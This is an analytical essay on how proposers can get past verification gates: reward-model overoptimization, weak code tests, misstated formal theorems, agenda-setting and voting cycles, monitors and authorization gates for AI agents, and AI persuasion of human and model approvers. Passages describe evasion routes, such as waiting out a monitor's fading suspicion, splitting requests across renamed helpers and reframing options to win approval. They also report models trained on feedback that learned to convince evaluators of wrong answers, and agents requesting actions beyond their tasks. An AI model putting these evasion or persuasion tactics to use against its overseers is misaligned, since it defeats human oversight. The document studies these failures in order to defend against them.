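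The glitch is a simple stand-in for *heavy-tailed* error, in which extreme values are rare but far less rare than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of what passes falls back to the average of all submissions as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no upper limit on value, the average true value of what passes instead grows without bound.

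They also examine a common safeguard in AI training, a penalty on a model for moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty may not help when the error is heavy-tailed, because a model that very rarely gives an answer with an extremely high score can have an enormous average score while hardly changing its behaviour.

Kwa and colleagues tested two *reward models*, which score a language model's answers by predicting what people would prefer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but the theorem about light tails also requires the error to be independent of the value, and they think that is probably untrue in practice. Independence guarantees that selection never does worse than picking at random, but that guarantee is lost if the drafts that score too high also tend to be worse than average.

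### Searching against a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues measured what happens with real reward models. People's judgements are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for them and supplied the "true" scores. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then searched for answers that the smaller ones scored highly. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the results fitted

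true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Independent normal error cannot produce a fall, so something worse was happening.

The proposer's capability made little difference in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. When they replaced a proposer of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked after almost the same amount of search, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same. The results depended on how hard the proposer searched and how good the check was.

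These were models from 2022, but newer work finds a similar limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. Their theory says that the largest achievable true gain grows roughly as

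√min{log *M*, *K*},

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the check and *K* is the amount of search, which for the best of *n* answers is about log *n*. Once *K* passes log *M*, more search gains the owner nothing unless the check improves as well. The number of drafts worth searching therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

However, the limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The experimental results closely fit the predicted dependence on *M*, but in several experiments log *M* without the square root fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Nobody has yet tested the law with human judges.

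Training against a fixed judge can produce the same rise and fall, as it did when Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model without a critic.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers use automated tests as a gate, and a test suite is usually exact about what it tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much the tests leave out. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

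That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After this adjustment, the AIs' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style, while some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The AIs also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally do. METR does not claim that the AIs were exploiting the tests. The study measures the gap when the proposer is trying to complete the task, and the gap would be at least as large for a proposer trying to exploit it.

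The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test too weak to catch an incomplete solution, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Many of the other faults made the tests reject good work, so a faulty check does not always favour the proposer.

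### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics has the most exact gates. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a small program can check every step of a proof. But the program checks the proof against a formal statement that someone has translated from ordinary language. A textbook problem may ask for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. If the translator leaves out the equality cases, Lean will accept a proof of the inequality alone.

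Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five popular collections and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically proved a defect in 398 cases. These numbers are not error rates, because the variants share many problems. The checks also cannot determine whether a statement means what its author intended.

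*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 formal statements and gives a better idea of the rate. Contributors have corrected 291 misstatements so far. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match the original. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could let a proposer pass by proving less than the owner wanted. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a popular collection of 488 problems and found 16 that nobody could prove as written, and others whose formal version was easier than the original.

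A proposer that searches widely may end up with a disproportionate share of easy statements. An AI system recently worked through 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine, all of which passed the checker. According to Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, those nine statements came from seven problems, and only four of the seven were settled beyond dispute. Of the other three, one depended on how to read a word, one was missing a part, and one was only a variant of the original question.

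### Better checks and better specifications

Defenders of the gate can reply that more effort on checking reduces both problems, and that chance errors are the easier of the two to reduce. If a submission has to pass two independent checks, each with a 1% error rate, a bad one passes both only once in 10,000 tries. The chance that at least one of 100 bad submissions gets through then falls from 63% to about 1%. This fails if both checks miss the same bad submissions, as two copies of the same model probably would. Where an exact check is possible, it removes chance errors.

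*FrontierMath Erdős* tests AI systems on 68 open conjectures selected by Adamczewski and Bloom. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose among existing formal statements where there were any and reviewed the new ones. An isolated checker accepts a submission only if it proves or disproves exactly the agreed statement from standard axioms. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. Systems searching that hard would probably have resolved more of the statements if many had contained errors that made them easy.

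A capable proposer can also help repair the specification. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI provers on their own statements, and when they inspect the results they mostly find misstatements, which they then correct. OpenAI reports that better models make flawed tests easier to find. A search that a hostile proposer could use to exploit a gap can also show the specification's owner where the gap is, provided she runs the search herself or sees everything it finds.

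She may still need to do some of the checking herself. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of formalising part of statistical theory with AI, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review until a person constructed counterexamples. The AI had repeatedly failed to prove them, and the paper recommends re-examining a statement when this happens.

This reply suits mathematics, because an expert can read a formal statement and compare it with the question she had in mind. But nobody has written down everything that a maintainer looks for in a code change, let alone everything that a user wants from an AI agent.

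An owner who cannot specify something may still be able to deny the proposer control over it. Vyas and Stoev did this when they made the masses in their physics problems read-only. In the budget example, the owner could fix the division at 0 and let the proposer choose only the size. She would then need no rule for judging divisions, but she would have to know which division she wants. If she employs the proposer because it knows more than she does about how to divide the money, fixing the division closes the gap in her check but also prevents her from using that knowledge.

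## Do many small approvals add up to control of the outcome?

A proposer that cannot get an outcome approved in one submission may be able to reach it through several, each of which the gatekeeper approves. If the gatekeeper is one person with consistent preferences who gains from every approval, that person must be better off at the end. But this can fail for a group that votes, or for a program that ignores what it has already approved.

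### Voting in a circle

Suppose three people vote on the search committee's proposals, and whatever a majority approves stands until a majority approves something else. The post starts empty, and the committee has found three applicants, W, X and Y. The preferences below come from an example by Ali and colleagues with four unnamed policies.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
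| Committee | W | X | Y | Empty post |
| Voter 1 | Empty post | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Empty post | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Empty post | W | X |

The committee first proposes Y, and voters 2 and 3 approve because they prefer Y to an empty post. It then proposes replacing Y with X, and voters 1 and 2 approve. Finally, it proposes replacing X with W, and voters 1 and 3 approve. W gets the job, although all three voters prefer an empty post to W.

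Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, because a majority would choose an empty post over W. A committee with a different favourite could have stopped earlier, so a committee can get any of the four results. The voters are no longer guaranteed a result that a majority likes at least as much as the default.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that such cycles are normal when policies differ in two or more ways and people prefer policies closer to their ideal. Unless some policy can survive a vote against every other, which is very rare, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to other kinds of preferences. A setter who knows what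 everybody wants can therefore lead short-sighted voters almost anywhere.

However, moving the policy far may take many successive votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, calculate a minimum number using a circle called the *yolk*. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is *r*, then *k* votes can move the policy at most 2*kr* further from the yolk's centre. With a radius of 0.05, moving the policy outwards by 1 takes at least 10 votes. It usually takes more because the proposals have to swing back and forth across the space. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, so a panel of three is probably much easier to steer away from the centre than a legislature.

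### Voters who look ahead

Voters who have seen this happen before might judge each proposal by where it will eventually lead. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly three rounds. In the last one, the committee proposes the applicant it likes best among those a majority prefers to the current position. We can find the results of longer games by working backwards from that round.

| Current position | Result with one round left | With two left | With three left |
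|---|---|---|---|
| Empty post | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |

In the first round the committee proposes Y. If the voters refuse, the post is still empty with two rounds left, and X will end up with it. If they approve, Y holds the post with two rounds left, and W will end up with it. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they approve Y, even though Y is voter 1's least favourite applicant. They win the next two votes for the same reason, and W is appointed again.

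Voters 1 and 3 both prefer an empty post to W, and together they could block every proposal. But if the post were still empty in the last round, voter 3 would join voter 2 in approving Y, the worst result for voter 1. A pact to block every proposal therefore works only if voter 3 can make a binding promise. Ali and colleagues leave open how much protection voting blocs could provide.

Their general result depends on a condition they call *manipulability*, which requires that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two. Then the setter gets its favourite from every starting point, given enough rounds, if and only if this condition holds. The number of rounds needed is at most one fewer than the number of policies. If a majority preferred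 X to W, the condition would fail and the committee could never move on from X.

The setter must also be free to choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that far-sighted voters restrain a setter who must announce the whole agenda in advance. In the example, such a committee could get X but not W.

On a line, manipulability normally fails, because once the policy is between the median voter's ideal and the setter's, a majority will reject any proposal that the setter likes better. For example, if the setter's ideal is 1, the median voter's is 0.3 and the default is 0, the setter gets 0.6 in the first round and can never improve on it. In two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span.

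With three or more dimensions, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideals, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter is far away. If a policy is at a distance of 1 from the setter's ideal, moving it sideways by 0.01, at right angles to the direction of that ideal, increases the distance by only 0.00005. The voters' ideals lie in different directions, so a majority will favor some sideways move. The setter can add to that move a shift towards its own ideal, large enough to outweigh its loss but small enough that the majority still gains.

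A setter with a one-dimensional question can therefore benefit from bundling it with other issues, including ones already settled the way it wants. The power to redistribute money has the same effect. In each round, the setter can win the other voters' support for taking one voter's share, and three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

The setter needs a deadline. If the committee could keep making proposals forever, the voters would know that appointing X would lead to W. With Y in the post, voters 2 and 3, who prefer Y to W, would refuse X, and Y would keep the job. Ali and colleagues prove that, with finitely many policies, a setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with no limit. The setter may therefore gain by inventing a deadline.

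### One gatekeeper, or several in one program

None of this works on a single gatekeeper with consistent preferences who sees exactly what she is approving. If she accepts each change only when she likes it at least as much as what it replaces, then

*u*(*d*) ≤ *u*(*x*₁) ≤ *u*(*x*₂) ≤ … ≤ *u*(*x*ₙ),

where *d* is the default and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the policies she approves in turn. She never ends below the default. If she looks ahead she may accept a temporary loss, but she has the same floor because she can always refuse everything. A member of a group who holds a veto has this protection too.

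A single verifier may behave like a group. For example, a program might score software for speed, readability and security, and accept a new version if it beats the current one on at least two.

| Version | Speed | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First change | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second change | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Third change | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The program accepts all three changes, and the final version is worse than the original on every score. Because the program doesn't look ahead, the proposer needs no deadline, and McKelvey's short-sighted voters are the better comparison. Three language models voting on whether a new version is better could fail in the same way if they have different standards.

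Which case applies depends on how the program combines the scores. Adding them up with fixed weights gives a single ranking, which cannot cycle, although a high speed score could still outweigh a large drop in security. If the program requires that no score falls, none can end below where it started, but the program will refuse many worthwhile trade-offs. Fixed pass marks also prevent cycles. If a version needs at least 5 on two of the three scores, the program judges it without comparing it to the current version, so a proposer gains nothing by reaching that version in steps.

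### Drift through small losses

Even a single score can drift downward if the program tolerates small losses. Owners often allow these losses because measurements are noisy, and a program that refused every apparent decline would reject many harmless changes. Suppose the program accepts any change that lowers the score by no more than 0.01 from its current value. A series of 100 accepted changes can then lower the score by a total of 1.

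On the line, this tolerance removes the best protection that agenda-setting theory offers, which is a default at the gatekeeper's ideal. If both are at 0.3, a proposer who makes a single offer to a strict gatekeeper has no influence. But with a tolerance of 0.01, the proposer can submit 0.31, then 0.32, and so on, reaching its own ideal of 1 after 70 approvals.

Measuring each change against the original state keeps the total loss to at most 0.01, however many changes there are. But a proposer could then undo any improvements made since, because the result would still be no worse than the original. Comparing each version with the best one so far prevents both problems. An owner whose needs change will sometimes have to reset the baseline. She should decide on each reset separately, since a proposer that could trigger resets could again accumulate small losses.

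Legislatures have a similar safeguard. Feld and colleagues point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally includes the status quo in the last vote, so the final outcome has to beat it. In the appointment example, only Y can beat an empty post, so the committee would get Y rather than W.

### Actions that are allowed separately but not together

Comparing each state with the original requires a score, but some harms come from combinations of actions, and scoring each action separately wouldn't reveal them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. A gate that checks each request against a list of permitted powers will grant both, one after the other. They also describe a limit of one active helper, which an agent could evade by enrolling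 four under different names. A spending limit wouldn't catch this if the helpers were free, as they are in the example.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reduces the problem to three capabilities, where having the first two together unlocks a forbidden third. An agent with only one of the first two is safe, but two agents with one each can together reach the third. Certifying each component separately therefore does not show that the whole system is safe.

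The gate has to keep a record of what it has approved. For the rule about reading and publishing, it needs one extra bit of memory to record whether the agent already holds one of the two powers. Like the gates in the containment proofs, it can then refuse any action that would lead to a forbidden state. The acceptance set now depends on the history, so a request that would have passed on its own can fail because of earlier approvals.

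*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules by the information the gate needs to enforce them. Some rules depend only on the current action, others on earlier events, such as where a payee's details came from, and others also on how long ago those events happened. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds that a gate with no memory cannot enforce limits on frequency or sequence unless another system stores the history and supplies it with every request. Ray's limit on what a gate can enforce does not rule out bans on combinations. A gate with memory can enforce them even if it can only stop the agent, according to a result by Fred Schneider cited in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026).

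*Tether* (2026) is a working example for AI agents that write code. It infers what the agent is doing from the operating system's records, because one command can hide many actions. It then applies rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions. In tests on two benchmarks, among runs whose actions it could represent, it caught every violation and wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs.

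The memory must also cover the right period and the right people. Zhu and Wang pool all permissions that come from the same issuer and controller, so an agent cannot reset a limit by asking for a new permission. They prove that an agent cannot evade the limits by splitting a request, but the proof holds only if every acquisition and use passes through the gate and the gate can identify which accounts the same party controls.

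In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study agents that take on one task after another without supervision. Common safeguards start afresh with each task. Wu and colleagues prove that if everything a monitor sees over the whole series is statistically the same in harmful and harmless cases, it will raise the alarm equally often in both. To catch 95% of harmful cases, it would also have to stop 95% of harmless ones, however intelligent it was. It can do better only with further evidence, such as a record of which requests the system refused earlier.

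If a monitor's suspicion score fades over time, an agent can wait until risky actions are allowed again. Suppose the score falls by 30% after each quiet task, and the monitor blocks risky actions while it is at least 0.5. An incident that scores 0.8 leaves 0.56 after one quiet task and 0.39 after two, so the agent only has to wait for two. In a test with these numbers, risky actions succeeded in no cases after one quiet task and in 97% of cases after two. When the score did not fade, none succeeded after one, two or four quiet tasks.

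With permanent memory, Wu and colleagues can limit the total harm. The expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*.

Here *B* is the number of flagged actions at which the system halts, *m* is the most irreversible actions it can take in one round of work, and *δ* is the lowest probability that a reviewer catches a round containing an unauthorised action that breaks no written rule. If *B* is 3, *m* is 2 and *δ* is 0.5, the limit is 8, however many rounds the agent runs. The weak point is *δ*, which is an assumption about how well the reviewer catches such actions. Permanent suspicion also has a drawback. In a test where nobody could clear the suspicion score, the system did not complete the full set of tasks in a single run.

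### Learning from refusals

McKelvey's setter knows everyone's preferences. A proposer that doesn't can learn them from refusals, if being refused carries no penalty. On the line, it can submit 1, then 0.99, then 0.98, and so on. A gatekeeper who accepts anything at least as good as the default will refuse 40 times and then accept 0.6, the same outcome as if the proposer had known her ideal from the start. Resubmission without penalty therefore removes the protection that private criteria gave her when there was only one offer.

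A gatekeeper who expects a better offer after each refusal may refuse 0.6 as well. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analyse this bargaining when there is no last round and neither side loses much by waiting. Suppose the gatekeeper's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and losses are squared distances. In one equilibrium, which they call *skimming*, the proposer starts with a high proposal and quickly lowers it. Each refusal suggests that the gatekeeper's ideal is lower than the proposer had hoped, and the proposer would rather ask for less than be left with the default. The gatekeeper foresees this and waits, so she ends up close to her ideal. If her ideal is 0.3, she gets about 0.3 instead of 0.6. Under these assumptions, no other equilibrium is better for the proposer.

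But patience doesn't always work. Suppose the gatekeeper's ideal is either 0.4 or 0.75, the proposer's is still 1, and each player's loss is the distance between the outcome and their ideal. The low type would accept anything up to 0.8, and the high type would accept 1. If the proposer asks for 1 first and plans to drop to 0.8, the high type will wait for 0.8 because it is closer to her ideal, so the proposer gets only 0.8 from either type.

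It can do better by *leapfrogging*. It first offers slightly less than 0.5. The low type accepts because this is close to her ideal and she expects the next offer to be 1, which she would refuse. The high type refuses because 0.5 and 1 are equally far from her ideal of 0.75, so she loses nothing by waiting. The proposer now knows it faces the high type and asks for 1, which she prefers to the default. It has no reason to lower this demand later, because it would have done so only to win over the low type, who has already accepted the generous first offer.

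Leapfrogging gives the proposer an average of about 0.5 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the probability of the high type, so it beats a flat 0.8 when *q* is above 60%. It leaves the low type 0.1 from her ideal instead of 0.4, and the high type 0.25 away instead of 0.05.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner prove that, under fairly general conditions, some equilibrium gives a patient proposer almost as much as it could get by committing to a sequence of offers in advance. A skimming equilibrium that is much worse for the proposer often exists too. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, and in some settings unfavorable expectations leave the proposer worse off than if it could make only one offer. The same analysis applies to a committee voting on options arranged along a line, if the proposer learns only whether each offer passed.

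An ordinary verifier accepts the first submission that meets its rule, even if a better one might follow, so stepping down works on it every time. But stepping down gains the proposer nothing if the owner has committed the program to accepting only 0.3, since the proposer can learn only that rule from the program's 70 refusals.

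## How real approvers respond to framing and persuasion

If a gatekeeper has consistent preferences and applies Bayes's rule correctly, a new description of facts she already knows will not change her decision. The limits that agenda-setting theory and information design place on a proposer depend on these assumptions, but experiments show that real approvers often violate them.

### One choice, two descriptions

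Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first group of 152 read that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

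Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. When the same outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, so people choose the gamble.

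If these students had voted by majority, a proposer who controlled only the wording could have won approval for either programme without lying or hiding anything. The questions were hypothetical, and a real approver with time to think might notice that the two descriptions match. Still, the result undermines the argument that the worst case depends only on the gate. Let *W* be the set of descriptions that the proposer can devise. The acceptance set is then

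*A*(*W*) = { *x* : the gatekeeper accepts *x* under at least one description in *W* }.

A proposer who writes better has a larger *W*, which can add submissions to *A*(*W*) but never remove any, so the floor can fall as the proposer becomes more capable.

People can also approve things separately that they would refuse as a package. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. In the first, 84% preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. The two popular choices add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better. Only 3% of people chose the better pair, but when another 86 people saw the combined options, all of them chose it. A single approver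 who judges submissions one at a time may therefore need protection, as a committee does, against separate decisions that combine badly.

### Stories that fit the facts too well

A proposer can also offer an interpretation of facts everybody already knows. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) work out what a persuader can achieve, assuming that people adopt whichever available explanation makes the known facts most likely.

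In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor will back his sixth if she thinks it has at least a 70% chance of success. She starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the rate never changes, her forecast after *S* successes in *K* attempts is (*S* + 1)/(*K* + 2). Counting all five companies gives 4/7, or 57%, so she refuses. The entrepreneur replies that the failures taught him how to run a company, so only the last three should count. Her forecast rises to 4/5, or 80%, and she invests.

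She accepts this story because it fits the record better. The probability of two failures followed by three successes is

- ∫ (1 − *θ*)² *θ*³ d*θ* = 1/60, or 1.7%, if the rate never changed
- ∫ (1 − *θ*)² d*θ* × ∫ *θ*³ d*θ* = 1/12, or 8.3%, if it changed after the second company.

The story fits the record five times better, and would even if it were false, because the entrepreneur saw the record before deciding where to put the change. A more careful investor would average over all four points where the change could have come, which gives the record a probability of only 3.8%. If she also thought that one entrepreneur in ten changes in this way, her forecast would be 61% and she would refuse. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume an investor who makes neither correction. They defend this assumption as broadly realistic, because people rely on experts for explanations and even scientists find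 it hard to correct for theories fitted to the data afterwards.

There is a limit to what a story can do. Let *p* be the gatekeeper's prior that a submission is good, and let *D* be the probability of the known facts under her own explanation. A rival story gives those facts probability *a* if the submission is good and *b* if it is bad. She adopts the story only if *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) is at least *D*. Her posterior is then

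*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)) ≤ *p* / *D*,

because *a* cannot exceed 1. Suppose a client believes that 20% of investment funds are good and that a fund had a 35% chance of high returns last year. No story about high returns can raise her belief that the fund is good above 20/35, or 57%. If the facts are unsurprising, they cannot justify a large change of mind.

This limit is much looser than the one on a prosecutor who can only choose the evidence. Suppose half of all defendants look calm in court and half look nervous, regardless of guilt. When a defendant looks calm, the prosecutor tells the judge that guilty people always look calm, while only 30% of innocent people do. With a 30% prior probability of guilt, a defendant would have a 51% chance of looking calm if this story were true. The actual chance is 50%, so the story fits what the judge sees slightly better than the truth does. The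 judge adopts it, concludes that guilt is 30/51 or 59% likely, and convicts. When a defendant looks nervous, the prosecutor tells the same story about nervousness, and the judge convicts again.

She now convicts every defendant and is right 30% of the time. She would have been right 70% of the time if she had ignored the defendants' manner. With designed evidence, the prosecutor could get at most 60% of them convicted. She applies Bayes's rule correctly within each story, but the prosecutor changes the story to suit the defendant.

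A judge who remembered the previous case would probably object. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) studies a stricter decision-maker, who rejects any interpretation that distorts how often each kind of news occurs. The prosecutor could satisfy her by changing 30% to 2/7, which makes calm and nervous defendants equally common. The judge would be safer if, before seeing the defendant, she required one story that covered both calm and nervous defendants. A single story that gets the frequencies right cannot raise her belief on average, so the 60% limit returns. This protection fails if the prosecutor can offer several stories. Aina considers a persuader who supplies one or more interpretations without knowing what the receiver will observe. If the prosecutor supplied both stories in advance, the judge would still pick the one that fitted the defendant in front of her.

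Publishing more facts may not help either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that facts with only one accepted interpretation constrain the persuader, while facts open to interpretation give the persuader more freedom. The exact details of any long record are improbable, so *D* is small and the limit on belief is loose. An investor willing to consider any story could come to believe that the sixth company has a 99% chance of success.

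Competition between persuaders brings out the truth when they produce evidence, but not necessarily when they offer rival explanations of existing evidence. If one persuader wants the investor to accept and another wants her to refuse, she adopts the explanation that best fits the record, which is that it was inevitable whatever the entrepreneur's ability. She then ignores the record and forecasts 50%. These results assume a naive audience, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions hold when the audience demands a better fit from more biased persuaders.

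### What people approve

Many AI agents ask for a person's permission before they act. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language and did not recommend approval.

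| Arrangement | Share of requests to overreach that people approved | Share of all overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 40% | 60% |
| AI reviewer refers some actions to the person | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 67% | 40% |

The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. In the third group, people could ban whole categories of action, but in 114 of their 140 rules they told the agent to ask each time. That group's results are harder to compare with the others, because Yan recruited some of its members separately and they saw only the requests that their own rules referred to them.

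Some of these approvals may have been sensible. People agreed to 90% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. They also agreed to nearly half of the requests to read private messages. The agent did not try to persuade anyone, so the study suggests how often people approve neutrally worded requests.

Programmers see far more of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. Like the near-perfect acceptance rate for judges, this figure is ambiguous because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request during a coding session was for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session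 to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not protecting their own work, and people with more to lose might do better. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check by default. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they examine a whole plan more closely than a single command.

Approvers seem to rate their own care more highly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

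### Training for approval

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can teach a model to produce more of them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks, and the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with a Gemini model in 2026, though its judge was another AI.

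In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, and used it to select a chatbot's replies. For two open Llama models, this increased the average change in participants' opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model scored replies on opinion change rather than approval, but, like a rater who cannot check the facts, it could give inaccurate replies high scores.

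### How well AI persuades people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and a model trained with ten times as much computing power changed opinions by about 1.6 points more. Among commercial models, size had no reliable relation to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training.

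The share of claims that were accurate was also about 13 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They estimate that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making models more persuasive rather than the cause of their persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

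Giving the models participants' personal details and earlier opinions added less than half a point on average. This is surprisingly little, since in information design a proposer gains a great deal from knowing exactly what will persuade the gatekeeper. The result does not quite contradict the theory, because the participants had no threshold for the models to aim at. A proposer facing a yes-or-no decision might make better use of what it knew.

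In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had cash incentives to win, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Before a second attempt, they had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them and practise against it.

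| Persuader | Average change of opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 10 |

No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In another of these experiments, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, so its advantage extended beyond survey answers.

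AI was also more persuasive than political advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, conversations with AI raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 14. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though Grok was still more persuasive than the video.

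Apart from the charity appeal, these experiments measured political opinions, which participants could change without consequence and nobody could mark as right or wrong. An approver who will be blamed for a bad decision may be harder to persuade, while one working through her fiftieth request may be easier. The results are better evidence of how persuaders compare than of how often they would sway a real gatekeeper.

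### Language models as persuaders and judges

A language model can also be the gatekeeper, and other models can learn to persuade it. Cheng and You trained a small Llama model to persuade another language model, rewarding it when the other model moved towards its claim. After training, it persuaded about as well as much larger models. The improvement carried over to models it had not trained against, so a proposer may be able to practise on one gatekeeper and then submit to another.

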